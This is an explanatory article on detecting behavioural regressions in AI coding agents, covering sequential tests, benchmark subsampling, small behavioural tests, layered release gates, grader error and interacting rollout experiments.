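Developers often want to stop a test early when the result looks clear. But if they check an ordinary significance test after every run and stop at the first alarm, the false alarm rate will be far above 5%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing library that allows early stopping and adds several other ways to save money.

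Telling a behavioural regression from noise begins with three verdicts instead of two. The developer sets a minimum success rate, and the testing library calculates a confidence interval from the runs. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is above the minimum, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a minimum of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs is still inconclusive after 100 runs but passes after 200. In a release pipeline, a pass allows deployment if the tests also cover enough of the agent's behaviour, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person.

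The rule for comparing two versions is different and has two weaknesses. A "fail" requires a statistically significant drop of at least a chosen size, say 10 points. If the true drop is exactly 10 points, the measured drop will be smaller about half the time, so the test catches it only about half the time, not the 90% Bhardwaj's theorem states. A "pass" requires only that the drop isn't significant and that the test had enough power. With a baseline of 90% and 215 runs per version, a release could pass with a measured drop of 5 points, even though the true drop might be just over 10. A non-inferiority test would be safer.

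AgentAssay uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test to stop testing early. Suppose a sound agent succeeds in 90% of runs and a regressed one in 80%. Starting from zero, a running score falls by ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.12 with each success and rises by ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69 with each failure, so one failure cancels about six successes. The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches +2.89, which takes at least twenty successes or five failures. These limits allow a 5% chance of failing a sound agent and a 10% chance of passing a regressed one.

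Bhardwaj reports that the test takes an average of 52 runs for the sound agent and 34 for the regressed one, but the paper's formula gives about 54 for both. A fixed-length test would need about 100, so this one still takes about half as many runs. But it compares the new version with a fixed rate of 90% and doesn't account for any uncertainty about the old version's true rate.

The library also reduces each trace to a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers that describe features such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, whether it recovered from errors and what it cost. Hotelling's *T*² test, which compares averages of several measurements at once, checks whether the fingerprints of two versions differ. The test could reveal that an agent now takes a longer route to the same answer. But it detects differences in either direction, so an agent that became cheaper would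 also trigger it.

AgentAssay also reuses old traces. For example, a developer who adds a rule against editing test files can check thousands of stored runs for violations without running the agent again. Traces of the previous version can also serve as the baseline for a comparison, which halves the number of new runs, provided that the model and environment haven't changed since those traces were recorded. As Bhardwaj states, old traces can't show what a new version will do.

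### Does AgentAssay save 78 to 100%?

The experiments compared five ways of testing on simple shopping, customer-support and programming tasks, with four models.

| Method | Runs of the agent | Claimed saving | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | – | 0.00 |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0.00 |
| Sequential test and fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 0.86 |
| Everything, including stored traces | 0 | 100% | 0.94 |

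The agents succeeded in every run, so the sequential test always stopped at the earliest point where an agent can pass. The 78% saving therefore applies to an agent that never fails. The theoretical saving of about half is a better guide for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

The power figures don't measure how well the methods detect regressions, because Bhardwaj didn't introduce any. The first two methods score zero because there was no drop in success to find. The fingerprint test reported a difference in 86% of cases, but nobody had established that the agent had become worse in any of them, so some or all could be false alarms. (Other parts of the paper give 79% instead of 86% for the fingerprint test, and 98% instead of 94% for the full system.) Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

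The 100% saving applies to checks that need only stored traces, such as the rule about test files. Because these checks run nothing new, they can't detect a regression in a new version. The runs were also tiny, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, compared with hundreds of thousands per task for Qwen Code. The fingerprints of a long programming session may not be as regular.

Bhardwaj estimates separately that all the techniques together could cut costs by a factor of 5 to 20. The estimate partly relies on running most tests with a cheaper model. This is risky for harness changes, since Cho found that the same prompt could help one model and hurt another. The three verdicts and the sequential test are well worth using, but there is no evidence yet for savings of more than about half on real regressions.

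### Can a team run fewer tasks?

A team can also save money by running only part of a benchmark. In November 2026, Asgari and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing tasks on ten benchmarks, using published results for 12 to 101 agents on each. No method was best at both estimating an agent's success rate on the full benchmark and finding as many of its failures as possible.

These are the median results on SWE-bench Verified when the agent attempts 100 of the 500 tasks:

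| How the tasks are chosen | Error in success rate | Failures found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 27 | $45 |
| By category | 1.8 points | 29 | $47 |
| By difficulty, as judged by a language model | 25.8 points | 53 | $80 |

The category method groups tasks by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it includes an error message, then takes one task from each group in turn. The difficulty method has a model rate several aspects of each task, then picks the hardest tasks. It finds nearly twice as many failures as random selection but makes the agent look far worse than it is.

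Random selection is a sensible default, because the evidence for the category method is weaker than it looks. The category method had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, and its reported advantage over random choice was statistically significant. However, the test counts all 298 combinations of benchmark and agent as separate evidence, even though the method chooses one fixed set of tasks per benchmark and every agent gets that same set. The method beat the average random set on seven benchmarks, but a single random set would also beat that average more than half the time. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, the method's error was 14 points, compared with 4 for random choice.

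Neither aim quite suits regression testing. A task that the old version always fails can't get worse, so if it always fails 53 of the 100 chosen tasks, a regression could appear on only the other 47. Hard tasks that the old version only just solves may be the most sensitive to a change, but the study didn't compare successive versions of one agent, so it can't confirm this.

### Google's small behavioural tests

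A benchmark score also doesn't show what went wrong. Mullen and Gunderman, who work on coding agents at Google, therefore recommend many small tests of single actions. One of their tests gives the agent a question about the weather in Mountain View and checks that it searches the web instead of answering from memory. They suggest starting with a test for one recent mistake. They see the main purpose of these tests as showing that a change hasn't made the agent worse, not celebrating a 2% improvement.

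They advise against blocking a code change because one noisy test failed. If a suite has 50 tests and each passes 95% of the time, all 50 will pass in only about 8% of runs of the suite (0.95⁵⁰). They instead run the tests in batches and track the pass rates over time. If one test's pass rate falls from 95% to 70%, about 33 runs before the change and 33 after it are enough to detect the drop with 80% power.

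Google's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* requires developers to label each test for Gemini CLI, its open-source coding harness, as one that always passes, usually passes or usually fails. A new test shouldn't start in the first group and can move there only after nightly runs. Each test must also check for at least one tool call. This prevents empty tests but makes it awkward to test that an agent doesn't call a tool, for example that it doesn't search the web when a user says hello. Google's *Integration tests* describes a similar nightly routine for memory use, which compares each result with a stored baseline.

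Mullen and Gunderman suggest a loop in which a model edits its own prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that the edits break nothing else. This needs more caution, because a test that passes 20% of the time whatever the prompt says has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Before accepting the winning prompt, the developer should rerun it many times on tasks that the loop didn't use.

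Small tests can only check behaviour that somebody thought to specify. Mullen and Gunderman treat them as a way for developers to make changes quickly and safely, alongside large benchmarks that check the final result.

### A release gate in layers

No single test is both cheap enough to run on every change and broad enough to catch every regression, so a team can use several layers of tests. The figures below are illustrative and assume that each run costs 45 cents and that the old and new versions attempt the same tasks.

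| Layer | What it catches | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic tests on every change | Broken budgets, stop conditions, permissions and message formats | Minutes of computing, no model calls | Any change in how the model behaves |
| Small paired suite on risky changes (50 tasks, twice per version) | A drop of about 10 points, or a 50% rise in tokens | $90 | Smaller drops and rare situations |
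| Broad suite before release (500 tasks, three times per version) | A drop of about 3 points on the benchmark | $1,350 | Whatever the benchmark doesn't contain |
| Internal use for several days | Odd behaviour in long or interrupted sessions | Staff time and delay | Problems of users unlike the staff |
| Gradual rollout | Faults that depend on users' machines, settings and habits | Delay, and harm to the first users | Small drops in quality, which are hard to measure without known answers |
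| Monitoring after release | Changes by the model provider, rising costs, new errors | Storage, analysis and false alarms | Wrong results that look right |

Changes to prompts, tool definitions, context management, default settings and the model count as risky. The deterministic tests can help identify other risky changes. If a change meant only to tidy the code alters the text of a recorded request, it should also be tested with the paired suite.

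The team should rerun the old version, alternating its runs with the new version's. If the team instead compares today's runs with last month's, a change by the model provider could look like a regression in the harness.

It should also decide in advance what to do with an inconclusive result. Waiting is reasonable for a change that only saves money, but a fix for a security hole should probably go out anyway, with closer monitoring.

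Running the broad suite on every release of a project that ships 12 times a week would cost about $16,000 a week, so it makes more sense to run it on one weekly candidate. Gemini CLI's schedule fits this approach. Google's *gemini cli* describes nightly builds and a weekly preview that may contain regressions and becomes the stable release a week later, with any fixes added. Comparing the results of preview and stable users can reveal crashes, but it is a poor way to measure a small drop in success, because people choose the preview for themselves and may be more expert or work on different tasks.

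A gradual rollout avoids that problem if the team assigns users at random. It might start with 1% of users, then move to 10% and 50% if nothing goes wrong, with a tested rollback ready. The team should keep each user on one version across sessions. Sessions from one user resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent sessions. With *m* sessions per user and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the number of sessions divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If each user has 20 sessions and the correlation is 0.1, then 10,000 sessions provide about as much evidence as 3,450 independent ones.

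Real users' tasks don't come with correct answers to check against, so the team has to rely on indirect signs, such as users undoing the agent's edits, repeating a request or stopping a run. Stop reasons, tokens per task and refused tool calls are easier to record. Breaking these figures down by model, session length and time since the last message would help reveal faults like Anthropic's clearing bug, which affected only sessions with a long pause.

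### When the score is wrong

Every layer that measures success depends on a grader, and graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader rejects a share *a* of correct results and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*b* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*).

If a grader rejects 10% of correct results and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a true fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% is measured as a fall from 74% to 71.6%. The measured drop is a fifth smaller, and detecting it takes about 5,390 runs per version instead of 2,940. Bhardwaj warns about language models used as graders, but multiplies the agent's success rate by the grader's accuracy, which leaves out wrong results that the grader accepts.

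Grading errors are a worse problem if they differ between versions. A model that grades written answers might score longer ones higher, so a harness change that shortens them would look like a regression. More runs wouldn't correct this. Pairing makes it easier to check, because the difference between the versions comes entirely from the tasks on which their results differ. In the earlier example, a person who didn't know which version produced which result could review a sample from that 13% of tasks. The team should also keep the grader's model and prompt fixed during a comparison.

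A benchmark can also become less useful over time. Users may move on to longer tasks than it contains, or the agent may solve so many of its tasks that the results reveal little. The mix of tasks also affects the overall score. Asgari and colleagues divided SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories and found that the five largest contain over a third of the tasks, while 30 contain only one task each. On issues from the web framework Django that mention no error, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 9 of the 59 with the shortest descriptions and 7 of the 14 with the longest. If a team's users mostly write long descriptions, the overall score will overstate how well the agent works for them, and a regression on such tasks will barely change it.

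A team can add tasks drawn, with permission, from its users' recent failures, and weight each category to match real use. Scores from the old and new benchmarks aren't comparable, so the team also has to run the previous harness version on the new tasks. Keeping some old tasks unchanged lets the team track the agent over a longer period.

### Experiments that interfere with each other

During a rollout, the same users may be in several experiments, and one experiment can hide or cause a problem in another. For example, an unrelated display change hid Anthropic's clearing bug in most command-line sessions.

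Suppose a bug lowers success from 80% to 70%, but another experiment hides it for 90% of users. The average then falls by only one point, to 79%. Detecting that drop takes about 25,600 runs per version, according to the earlier table. If the team knew to look at the other 10% of users separately, 290 runs per version would be enough.

To detect interactions between experiments, the harness has to record every active experiment in each run's version manifest. Assigning users to each experiment independently ensures that all combinations occur. But ten experiments form 45 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms. It is more practical to test only pairs that affect the same part of the harness, such as two changes to the stored reasoning, and to avoid running risky pairs on the same users at the same time.

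Keeping a small group of users out of all experiments is also useful. If ten changes each look harmless but together make the agent worse, comparing other users with this group can reveal the drop. These users wait longer for improvements, and the group must be large enough to detect the combined drop.
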